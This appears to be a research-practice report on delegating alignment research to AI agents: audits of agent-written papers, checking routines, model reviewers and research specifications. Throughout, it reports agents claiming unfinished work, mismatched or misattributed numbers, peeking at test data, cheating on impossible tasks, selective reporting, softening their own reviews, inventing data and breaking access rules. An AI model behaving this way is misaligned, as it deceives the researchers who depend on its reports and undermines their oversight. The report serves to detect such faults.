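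It will be harder to train models to choose among safety projects. Developers could train on researchers' ratings, but unfiltered ratings show almost no agreement. Paired discussion and confidence filters produce cleaner ratings, but ten researchers rating 135 proposals yielded only 92 usable pairs. Training on the outcomes of finished projects would be better in principle, but much slower. Models from mid-2026 also did not clearly outperform those from late 2025 on TASTE, although models got much better at coding and at choosing experiments over that period.

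None of this shows that people are good at choosing safety projects. Researchers can agree and all be wrong, or disagree because one of them has seen something the others missed. Ratings of untested ideas can also mislead. Kanke describes earlier work in which experts rated models' ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. The most useful experiment would be to fund a random selection of the proposals researchers disagree about, then see whose predictions were right.

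This matters for Africa's advice to spend money on senior researchers with good taste. The best of them may have far better taste than the ten raters in TASTE, most of whom were early in their careers or had only a few years' experience. But a funder who asks one colleague to rate a candidate's proposal will learn little about whether a second colleague would agree. A record of predictions that came true would be stronger evidence of good taste, and newcomers could start recording their predictions with their first small experiments.

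The clearest sign that people still have an advantage is in how they judge which results to trust. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. People usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and so rarely dropped an idea partway through. A standing instruction to repeat important runs might fix much of this, but a researcher would need to know to give it.

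## Checking experiment code and analyses written by models

A careful reader can see when Fable 5.1 has skipped repeat runs, but many other faults in agents' research don't show in the paper. Researchers have found these faults by comparing papers with their code, logs and saved results. Such faults are common, though the newest models make fewer of them.

### Audits of agent-written papers

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open research problems from scientists, most with ties to American national laboratories, and had nine agents each write a paper on every problem. The scientists listed what a successful paper must establish and what would make it untrustworthy, such as a number that can't be traced to any log. GPT-6 Astra graded each paper four times against these lists. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the part about trustworthiness.

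| Fault | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports results for the methods it compares against | 15 |
| The code contains typed-in results that the paper presents as computed | 2 |

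One broken condition was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 failures were not necessarily all fraud. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the judgments and found that a typical failing paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. After setting aside 45 that weren't results, they found that 158 came from the right place and 53 didn't. Of those 53, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper presented a standard deviation as an error rate, and another gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead when the only matching value was a time in seconds. Looking only for invented numbers would therefore miss most of these errors, and a program that just checked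 whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

The rates depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 claimed work it hadn't done in nine of its 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 in two and GPT-6 Astra in one. GPT-6 Astra also passed the whole integrity check 11 times, but it was grading its own papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, OpenAI's agents still did best, but Opus 5.5 passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed only 6. The ranking of developers is therefore more reliable than the pass rates.

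*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 117 computer science papers written by three older agents. Two of the researchers inspected each paper alongside its files. Numbers or settings in the paper didn't match the files for 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. About half of all the papers rested on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single random seed.

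These faults were hard to see from the papers alone. An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42) and well above Codex's 4.93. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared.

People's papers contain errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a program that recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. But researchers who wrote the analysis themselves can usually say where a number came from, and those who delegated it may not know.

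### False reports of finished work

Agents also sometimes tell users that they have finished when they haven't. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Impossible tasks are a worst case, however, and Chen and colleagues detected cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' records.

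Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour that an alignment researcher saw in real projects, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse, the tendency of models that learn "A is B" not to learn "B is A". The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report, usually the harder parts that a program couldn't easily check. If the researcher asked whether it had followed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Asking takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing every time.

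The researcher gives agents unusually hard tasks with little supervision, so most users probably see less of this. In the post, the researcher put a 70% chance on the problem shrinking greatly within a year. The low counts for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Lee and colleagues' audit suggest it is shrinking.

Asking an agent to check its own work more thoroughly doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 agent runs and found that in 58 the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete or correct. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of methods at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing experiments, but the program took its list from the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. As a result, the program reported 41 of 41 experimental runs complete when four planned runs were missing.

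### Selective reporting and unsupported conclusions

A paper can mislead even if every number in it is correct. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which all true effects were zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". At the usual threshold, a test chosen in advance would give a false positive 5% of the time, but the agents reported a significant result 54–98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%.

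The agents could do this without faking anything, because they looked at the data before choosing which test to report. The request for something compelling also encouraged them. An alignment researcher who asks an agent to test whether a model behaves differently under pressure gives the agent similar freedom, since it can choose the prompts, the scoring threshold and which results to emphasise.

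Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by rerunning the agent on many random subsets of the data. They measure how often it chooses the same analysis, both overall and when that analysis gives a favourable result. The second rate divided by the first, λ, shows how much the results influenced the choice. If an agent picks an analysis 30% of the time overall and 60% of the time when its result is favourable, λ is 2, and a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

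In simulations, replaying the agent brought false positives back to nearly 5%. The agents' own corrections for multiple tests didn't fix the problem, because the list of tests they corrected for also depended on the data. But replaying can't correct for a researcher who reads the first result and asks the agent to try something else. For an important result, it is simpler to write down the analysis before anyone sees the data.

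An earlier audit, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), found a different kind of selection. When two automated research systems could choose their own benchmarks, they tended to pick ones where existing methods did well, or the first few on the list. Neither system peeked at the test data.

Agents can also mistake random variation for improvement. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that in a contest to speed up model training, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most of the agents' modifications did, so repeating each apparent success before building on it would have avoided many of those experiments.

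In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research close to alignment. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One paper, partly by the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data have changed. The agent did the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded its work and rejected both of its papers because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In the project on data changes, for example, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

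The graders knew that an agent had written the papers and had their own favoured approaches, which may have made them harsher. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented results. The agent supplied code to reproduce every number and caught a statistical error that had made its main finding look wrong. Tracing the papers' numbers back to the logs would have turned up little, because the problem was in the reasoning. Only someone who knew what evidence the conclusion needed could find it.

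### Why plausible code is hard to check

Mistakes in experiment code are harder to notice when the code runs to the end and prints a number in the expected range than when it stops with an error or prints nonsense. For example, a program that can't find the fine-tuned model it is supposed to test might load the original model without warning, which programmers call a silent fallback. The results would then show that fine-tuning changed nothing, and a researcher might well publish that as a negative finding. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues counted silent fallbacks separately, so their audits don't show how common these are.

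Automated checkers also have more trouble detecting faults that look plausible. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), checkers with access to logs caught nearly all the execution failures researchers had planted, but fewer of the inconsistencies between a paper and its code.

Experience of reviewing people's code may not transfer well either. Tidy code with sensible names used to be a sign that its author had thought about the problem, but agents write tidy code for bad experiments too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents also make mistakes people wouldn't. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested for secretly pursuing its own goals. There may also be nobody who can explain the code. The developer Florian Herrengt, quoted by Willison, describes asking a colleague who had built a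 feature where its data came from. The colleague didn't know and offered to ask Claude.

Alignment experiments often have no known right answer, so researchers can't tell from the result alone that a bug has turned a deception rate of 3% into 30%. Researchers also often have a model grade the outputs, and any consistent grading mistakes bias the result.

Adding a second automated grader helps less than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the two kinds tended to be wrong on the same items. A researcher therefore still needs to compare a sample of the grades with careful human ones, even when the graders agree.

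### An invented example: a deception classifier

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to build a classifier that detects deception from a language model's internal activity. The agent writes 50 templates, each a short scenario with blanks for names and amounts, and fills in each one 20 ways to make 1,000 prompts. In 25 of the scenarios the model has a reason to deceive, so the agent labels those prompts deceptive and the rest honest. It trains the classifier on 800 randomly chosen prompts, tests it on the other 200, and reports 98% accuracy.

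The code has no bugs, and no prompt is in both the training set and the test set. But each template has about 16 prompts in the training set and 4 in the test set, so the classifier can learn to recognise the 50 scenarios and remember the label for each without learning anything about deception.

A standard check is to shuffle the 1,000 labels at random and train again. Accuracy drops to about 50%, but this doesn't rule out inflation from the templates. Shuffling by row gives each template a mixture of labels, so recognising the template no longer helps, and the check can't detect that it helped before. The check would have caught other mistakes, such as testing the classifier on its own training prompts, because a flexible classifier can memorise even random labels.

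Shuffling by template does expose the fault. The researcher randomly assigns a label to each of the 50 templates and gives that label to all 20 of its prompts. Accuracy stays near 98%, even though the labels now have nothing to do with deception. Splitting by template, with 40 for training and 10 for testing, also exposes the fault and gives a fairer estimate of how well the classifier works on new scenarios. Suppose accuracy on the 10 test templates falls to 61%.

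Even the 61% accuracy may be due to chance. The 200 test prompts now come from only ten scenarios, and the classifier may get all 20 versions of a scenario right or all of them wrong. If so, the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for 200 independent prompts. The researcher needs to test on more scenarios to tell whether the classifier does better than guessing.

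Splitting by template misses other faults. If most of the deceptive scenarios involve money, a classifier that detects mentions of money will also do well on new scenarios. Collecting honest and deceptive answers to the same scenario would reveal this. If the model answered honestly in some scenarios that the agent labelled deceptive, no shuffle or split will show it, so somebody has to read the answers. Passing a check for one class of error is no evidence that the others are absent. As in the excrement experiment, finding these faults requires understanding the data rather than being able to write code.

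### A checking routine

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and go further as more comes to depend on the result:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read raw outputs | Refusals, cut-off answers, wrong labels, bad grading | Rare faults, leaks between training and test data |
| Recount the data | Missing runs, duplicates, dropped failures | Data that are complete but wrong |
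| Recompute one figure by hand | Numbers from the wrong run or metric | Correct sums on a badly designed experiment |
| Plant a known effect | Code that couldn't have found the effect | Effects with a different cause from the one claimed |
| Run controls | Leaks, noise, simpler explanations | Explanations nobody thought of |
| Reimplement independently | Bugs, steps missing from the description | Mistakes in the description itself |

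Reading 30 randomly chosen outputs takes perhaps half an hour and has a 96% chance of turning up at least one example of a fault that affects 10% of outputs. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is 26%, so it also helps to read the outputs that contribute most to the result, such as every answer the grader labeled deceptive.

Researchers should recount the examples, runs and seeds, including how many the code discarded at each step. They should start from the original plan, because an agent's own list of experiments may leave out the same runs that its schedule left out, as Fable 5's list did.

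To recompute a figure, the researcher should start from the saved outputs rather than the agent's summary of them. One number picked at random is worth checking as well as the headline result. Opus 5.5 did well on the few important numbers that the judge examined in Lee and colleagues' audit, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker could trace only 14% of all the numbers in its papers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The checker misses many sound numbers, so this doesn't prove that the rest were wrong, but the results suggest that headline figures can be more reliable than the rest of a paper.

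Planting an effect means giving the code a problem with a known answer. In the deception example, the researcher could add the same odd word to every deceptive prompt. The classifier should then score close to 100% even on new templates. If it doesn't, the code may be reading the wrong model's activity or mixing up the labels. An equally useful check is to run the analysis on data with no effect, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, and see whether it finds one anyway.

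Controls take more work because they require new runs and because someone has to think of the rival explanation. Examples include shuffling by template and repeating the main run with several seeds. On a small project, an agent can run either within an hour once someone asks.

Another person or agent should do an independent reimplementation from the written description, without seeing the original code. If the results agree, a coding bug is unlikely, though two copies of one model may make the same mistake. If they disagree, the new version may be the faulty one. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that agents have largely failed to reproduce published machine-learning results.

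Ordinary software tests are still useful, but they catch only the faults their author thought of. After an agent had written automated tests, Willison asked it to try out a new feature by hand, and this turned up two minor faults the tests had missed.

### Using a second model as reviewer

A second model can do much of this checking, but current models aren't reliable enough to approve each other's work alone. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, all from OpenAI, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Across pairs of right and wrong code written for the same task by the same author, reviewers accepted the right one and rejected the wrong one only 4–19% of the time. The reviewers saw limited information and might have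 done better with logs or the ability to run tests.

A reviewing model from another developer can find different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. The data are also imperfect, because Song dropped one batch of Claude reviews of doubtful origin and couldn't verify the others.

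*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives stronger evidence that the reviewer's ability matters. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code by GPT-5.5, it fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed code by Opus 4.7, it fixed 3 and broke 13. So a different model is not always a useful reviewer, and letting it edit the code directly can make the code worse.

Adding more reviewers also helps less than it seems to, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between models that were individually more accurate, so the problem may grow as models improve. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

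n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten judges this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of their comparisons, ignoring the overlap made one system look significantly better than another when the evidence didn't support it.

The agent that did the work can also influence its reviewer. The researcher at Redwood Research found that agents sometimes gave their own reviewers instructions that led to softer reviews. The agents' write-ups could also convince a reviewer that they had succeeded when they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look specifically for that kind of cheating. Reviewers without that instruction missed much more.

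Researchers should therefore write the reviewer's instructions themselves, name the faults to look for, and give the reviewer the code and logs instead of the author's summary. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* found that access to logs made it significantly easier to detect faults such as reporting only the best results.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes agents that reviewed 72 student research projects and reliably found technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether numbers they had checked by hand came from the right source. It accepted 95% of the sound numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong experiment or metric. Combining it with their automatic checker worked better. On numbers they hadn't used to tune either method, 51 of the 52 that both approved were sound.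 But both approved only about half of the sound numbers, so someone still had to check every number that didn't get both approvals.

Human reviewers also miss many errors. The same survey cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of only 2.6 of nine major errors in a paper. A research group can measure how well its own reviewers, both people and models, catch errors by planting known faults, such as a split by row, in otherwise sound experiments and counting how many each finds. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

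## Specifying research tasks and delegating them to agents

A researcher's skill at catching errors also helps decide which tasks are worth giving to an agent in the first place. Delegating a task saves time when

s + v + (1 − p)r + qC < h

The left side is the expected cost of delegating, and h is the time the task would take by hand. Here are values for an invented task, with times in minutes:

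| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Time to do the task oneself | 180 |
| s | Time to specify it | 20 |
| v | Time to check the result | 30 |
| p | Chance that the result is usable | 0.46 |
| r | Time to repair an unusable result | 120 |
| q | Chance that an error gets past the check | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| C | Cost of an error that gets through | 600 |

The value of p is the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help in October, according to EconoTimes. The other values are guesses, including the 600 minutes, which represents the day or more a researcher might lose by building further experiments on a wrong number.

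Specifying and checking take 50 minutes, and the expected repairs add about 65. If q is 0.1, missed errors add another 60, so delegating takes about 175 minutes and saves only five. If q is 0.2, they add 120, and delegating takes about 235 minutes, nearly an hour more than doing the task by hand. The two options take the same time when q is about 0.11.

So the same agent, given the same request, can be worth using for one researcher and not for another. Since 54% of the results are unusable, a q of 0.1 means the researcher accepts a little under one in five of the bad ones, and a q of 0.2 means more than one in three. A researcher with a q of 0.2 who spends an extra half hour checking has to get q below 0.06 for delegation to be worthwhile.

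The formula is only a rough guide. It includes time for repairing errors that nobody noticed, although leaving that time out gives 163 and 211 minutes and doesn't change either conclusion. It also leaves out human mistakes. If the researcher would introduce an undetected error 5% of the time, the expected time for doing the task by hand rises to 210 minutes, and delegation saves time up to a q of about 0.16. Finally, the formula doesn't count the value of the practice a junior researcher would get from doing the task.

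One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* proposes a simpler version with three quantities: the time a person would need, the chance that the AI succeeds, and the time spent requesting, waiting for and evaluating its work. Its example comes from GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks that took experts seven hours on average. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 72% of the time, and checking its work took an hour. Someone who tried the AI first and redid the failures by hand would save about three hours per task. This calculation leaves out errors that the checker misses. That is reasonable when an expert can recognise bad work on sight, but much less so for experiment code.

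### What a research specification contains

One Useful Thing points out that many professions already have documents for handing over work, such as film directors' shot lists and the Marines' five-paragraph orders, and that these work well as instructions for agents. They usually cover the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the recipient's authority, the required outputs, and what counts as finished. Instructions for an experiment need to cover more, because reasonable-looking choices along the way can change the answer.

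*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated study of anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the study, varying the model, the system prompt, the handling of outliers and a few other choices. Language models showed strong anchoring, none at all, or the reverse, depending on the version, so an agent that picks a version without instructions is in effect picking the result.

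Vaccaro's remedy is a form that researchers fill in before collecting data. They list the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for refused or garbled answers. If a model grades the outputs, they also list that model's version and instructions. They must disclose how many prompts they tried beforehand. Most of this can go straight into a request to an agent.

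Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model gives in more easily to users who say they are experts. A vague request would be "Test whether the model is more sycophantic towards experts and write up the results." A precise request for the same experiment might look like this:

| Part | Precise request |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a user's claim to be an expert make the model more likely to abandon a correct answer? |
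| Hypothesis | The model gives in at least 10 percentage points more often. |
| Fixed and free choices | Fixed: the model version, the sampling settings and the wording of every message. Free: how to organise the code and draw the chart. |
| Data | 400 questions from a named multiple-choice test, all of which the model gets right five times out of five. |
| Controls | The same objection from a user who mentions an unrelated job, and from one who mentions no job. |
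| Measure | The share of answers that switch to the wrong option the user proposed. Count refusals separately. |
| Stopping rule | A pilot on 20 other questions, then one full run with no further changes. Spend at most $50. |
| Reporting on failure | If the data won't load or over 5% of answers are unreadable, stop and report it. Never substitute other data or another model. Report a null result as such. |

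An agent could easily go wrong on the vague request without breaking any instruction. It might interpret "sycophantic" as flattering and measure how warmly the model praises an essay. Even if it chooses to measure switched answers, it might write 50 questions that include some the model gets wrong at first, so some of the switches would be corrections. It might also have the user explain the objection in the expert messages but only disagree in the ordinary ones, so the model may be responding to the argument rather than the claimed expertise.

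The first attempt shows no difference, so the agent rewrites the messages and tries again. On the fourth attempt, the model gives in to experts 36% of the time and to other users 18% of the time, a barely significant difference at the usual threshold. The agent stops and reports that the model defers to experts.

The precise request rules out each of these mistakes and uses a larger sample. If the model gives in about 30% of the time, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points with 400 questions per condition and 9 with 50, so only the larger study could reliably detect a 10-point gap. But the request keeps only questions that the model always gets right. The model is probably least likely to give in on these, so the result may not hold for harder questions.

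Writing such a request could easily take more than 20 minutes, but much of that time goes on designing the experiment, which the researcher would have had to do anyway. A reader of the One Useful Thing article also commented that explaining an idea to an agent often makes them rethink it.

The last two parts are easy to forget because they matter only when something goes wrong. *You and Your Research Agent*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes agents that made up synthetic data when they couldn't fix a bug. One explained that it couldn't download the dataset, so it would draw the trend it expected to see. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gives agents an honest alternative. They have 60 minutes to reproduce a figure from a published paper, and their instructions ask for the most faithful smaller version if the full experiment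 won't fit. A prompt in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity, deliberately presses the agent to complete its report despite errors or missing data. Researchers can create the same pressure by accident when they ask for a finished write-up by morning.

### Studies of specification quality

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with 72 people who had taken courses in writing software requirements. Each person used ChatGPT to write one of two short Python programs, one of which suggests free times for a meeting. A third went straight to prompting. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance criteria. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked what must always be true, what the program must never do, how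 it should handle unusual cases and how it should break ties.

Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Programs written without a template failed 21.5 tests on average. The short template reduced this to 19.7, and the long one to 11.4, which is 47% fewer than with no template. So the structure contributed little, and most of the gain came from making people write down rules they would otherwise have left to the model. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

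The 47% drop is uncertain because it was highly significant in a simple comparison of the groups, but not in a model that adjusted for the task and corrected for multiple comparisons. The participants used the free version of ChatGPT-4o, which is now very old. The hidden tests included plausible rules that the task description didn't mention, so they partly measured whether people thought of the same rules as the experimenters. That is a fair test of specification, but it probably exaggerates the benefit for tasks with fewer unstated rules.

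People who wrote no specification overestimated the share of tests their program would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those who used the long template underestimated it by 22. Onagh and Nayebi count this as better calibration, but the error was about as large in the other direction. Underestimating is still safer for research, because in the delegation formula each error an overconfident researcher misses adds 600 minutes, while an underconfident researcher does some unnecessary checking.

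The study also tried to identify which parts of a specification helped most. Statements of what must always hold and what must never happen were associated with more passed tests, while acceptance criteria were associated with fewer. But only the long template had fields for those statements, and only the short one had a field for acceptance criteria, so this comparison mostly repeats the difference between the groups.

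*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 48 computer tasks, removing different kinds of information from the instructions, for a total of 20,160 runs. With full instructions, agents completed the task without breaking any rules in 76.5% of runs. Removing the goal cut this to 12.5%, and removing context, such as which data source to trust, cut it to 19.4%. When the instructions left out the rules about what agents could do or access, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke at least one rule every time. The test's design partly explains this result, since agents had access to forbidden tools and weren't told what was forbidden.

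With three of the four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), agents given incomplete instructions asked for the missing information in only about one run in ten. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to these questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when the rules were missing. An agent can notice that it doesn't know what to produce, but it carries on if it doesn't know about a rule. A control missing from a research request is much more like a missing rule than a missing goal, so an agent probably won't ask about it.

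Two other studies suggest which details matter most. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that search the literature and write reports. Omitting the scope of a question or making its technical terms vaguer substantially lowered the quality of the answers, while omitting the user's preferences mattered much less. The agents' citations remained accurate, so checking them wouldn't reveal that a report had answered the wrong question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested instructions for managing computer systems. As the instructions became vaguer about which system to change, the share of actions that affected the wrong one rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Researchers run a similar risk when they ask an agent to test "the fine-tuned model" in a folder that contains six fine-tuned models.

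More detail isn't always better. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found 54 cases in which making a programming problem less precise turned a wrong answer from Claude Sonnet 4 into a correct one. And as mentioned earlier, Anthropic's agents did worse at weak-to-strong supervision when they had to follow a fixed workflow. A researcher can avoid much of this by specifying the comparison and the measure tightly while leaving the method open. But leaving the method open may make cheating more likely. In preliminary trials for *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of reward hacking, agents cheated less when they had strict instructions to follow a scientific process and tighter limits on what they could do. This evidence is weak because the trials were few and unrepeated.

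### How researchers direct agents

Researchers who have described their methods mostly agree on splitting work into small pieces. In *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, each piece is one experiment with one headline result, written up so that someone who knows the field but not the project can follow it. The write-up gives the result first, then enough detail to show what the agent did, then an interpretation. This makes each piece easier to check and lets the author combine several into a paper later.

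Giving agents the necessary background is harder. Goodfire found that software agents can often get by with the current code, but research agents also need to know which ideas people have already tried and abandoned, what colleagues concluded in a chat thread, and which hunches came out of weeks of work. The *Tips* post describes keeping all such notes in one channel that agents can read. *A Scalable Workflow for Herding AI Agents Toward Your Goals* relies on a written specification, which agents test by predicting how long each experiment will take and what the result will be before they run it. Any wrong prediction leads to a correction in the specification.

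Opinions differ on how many agents to run and how to use them. *A Scalable Workflow* limits its managing agent to about five others at a time, because more reports would overload its memory. The *Tips* post describes constant switching between sessions as exhausting and advises against starting experiments just to keep agents busy. Goodfire sometimes gives several agents the same open-ended question and treats matching conclusions as a replication, although copies of one model can share a mistake.

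These sources disagree most about human review. In *A Scalable Workflow*, a person ideally reads a summary at the end and does one last quality check. The managing agent shows its work only when the work is flawless or at least eight attempts have failed. This is dangerous for an experiment, though it may be fine for the author's phone app, because an agent that retries until its own review passes may simply find a version whose flaws the review can't detect. Others recommend earlier review. *Agentic LLMs for research and development* recommends reading each finished change and then saving a checkpoint. Wei's guide to using agents for machine-learning research advises people to design the overall structure of the code themselves. Wei finds that Claude can work in a messy codebase but people can't, so a researcher who leaves the structure to Claude may lose the ability to check the code.

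Some researchers also doubt that research can be specified in advance. Goodfire argues that the most interesting questions can't be reduced to a checklist, or even given a stopping point, because researchers have to follow surprises. By contrast, Liu (2026) argues in *The Rise of AI-Native Researchers* that an agent can do any task a person defines perfectly, and spends at least half of the available time on planning. A researcher at New York University similarly reports in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* (2026) that Claude Code can write perfect code for a very concrete task. A commenter on *A Scalable Workflow* spends most of the day working out what the specification should be.

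Goodfire gave an agent a model trained on DNA, a tool for finding patterns inside the model and the genome of a bacterium, and asked it to find "interesting" features. This vague request worked, and the agent found a feature that human researchers had already considered worth publishing. But Goodfire could recognise the success only because people had found that feature before. A vague request is fine for exploration like this as long as the researcher treats the output as a list of leads. The researcher can then write a precise request to test any promising lead on new data.

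### Whether better models make specification less necessary

Better models have already removed the need for some kinds of instruction. *My week using Claude Code* describes giving models a four-step analysis task that began with grouping a table of results and ended with a chart. GPT-4 failed at the first step however the request was worded, while GPT-5 completed all four in one conversation. In an interview with Willison, a member of the Claude Code team recalled that users of the first version, in early 2025, had to watch it closely as it worked. Skill at breaking coding tasks into tiny steps for older models has probably lost most of its value.

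The GPT-4 example also shows that a good specification is worth little if the model can't carry it out. As models improve, precise requests therefore become more valuable at first, because the usefulness of the result then depends mainly on the request.

A more capable model still lacks information that exists only in the researcher's head. In the *AM-Bench* tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models with full instructions but worst on average with incomplete ones. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* also found that agents with stronger training in research were more sensitive to missing details. These comparisons cover only a few models, and developers could train future ones to ask more questions.

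Suppose a better agent raises p from 0.46 to 0.9 in the invented task. Only 10% of results are then bad, so delegating takes at most 122 minutes even if the researcher misses every bad result, and nearly anyone should delegate. But a result counts as usable only if it answers the researcher's question, so a vague request can keep p low however capable the agent is. Mistakes can also do more damage as people delegate larger projects, because a bad choice of measure at the start can spoil a week of the agent's work instead of an afternoon's.

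Models can also help to write the specification. Another reader of the One Useful Thing article noted that Claude Code can ask its user multiple-choice questions and draft the instructions from the answers. This could save a lot of time, and good questions might well remind the researcher of forgotten controls. But the researcher still has to approve the draft, and someone who doesn't understand why the expert experiment needs a condition in which the user has an unrelated job won't notice if that condition is missing.

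## Controlled experiments on speed and learning with AI help

A newcomer who leaves the specification, the code and the debugging to an agent may finish sooner but learn less. Usage records can't show whether this happens, because people who delegate a lot may differ in other ways from people who don't. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by assigning AI help at random.

### Learning a new Python library

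*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Alignment researchers write similar code when they send hundreds of questions to a model in parallel. All 52 programmers used Python at least weekly and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio.

Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with written instructions and web search. They first wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, then wrote code to fetch records and handle missing ones. A random half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering Trio's concepts, reading code and finding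 errors.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The time limit may have reduced the measured difference, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67% (p = 0.01).

That 17-point gap is the difference between the two groups' percentage scores. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower, so the common description "17% lower" is easy to misread. The published figures also disagree slightly. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points, and a chart in Anthropic's summary of the study shows the group without AI scoring about 65%. The true gap is therefore probably closer to 15 percentage points than 17.

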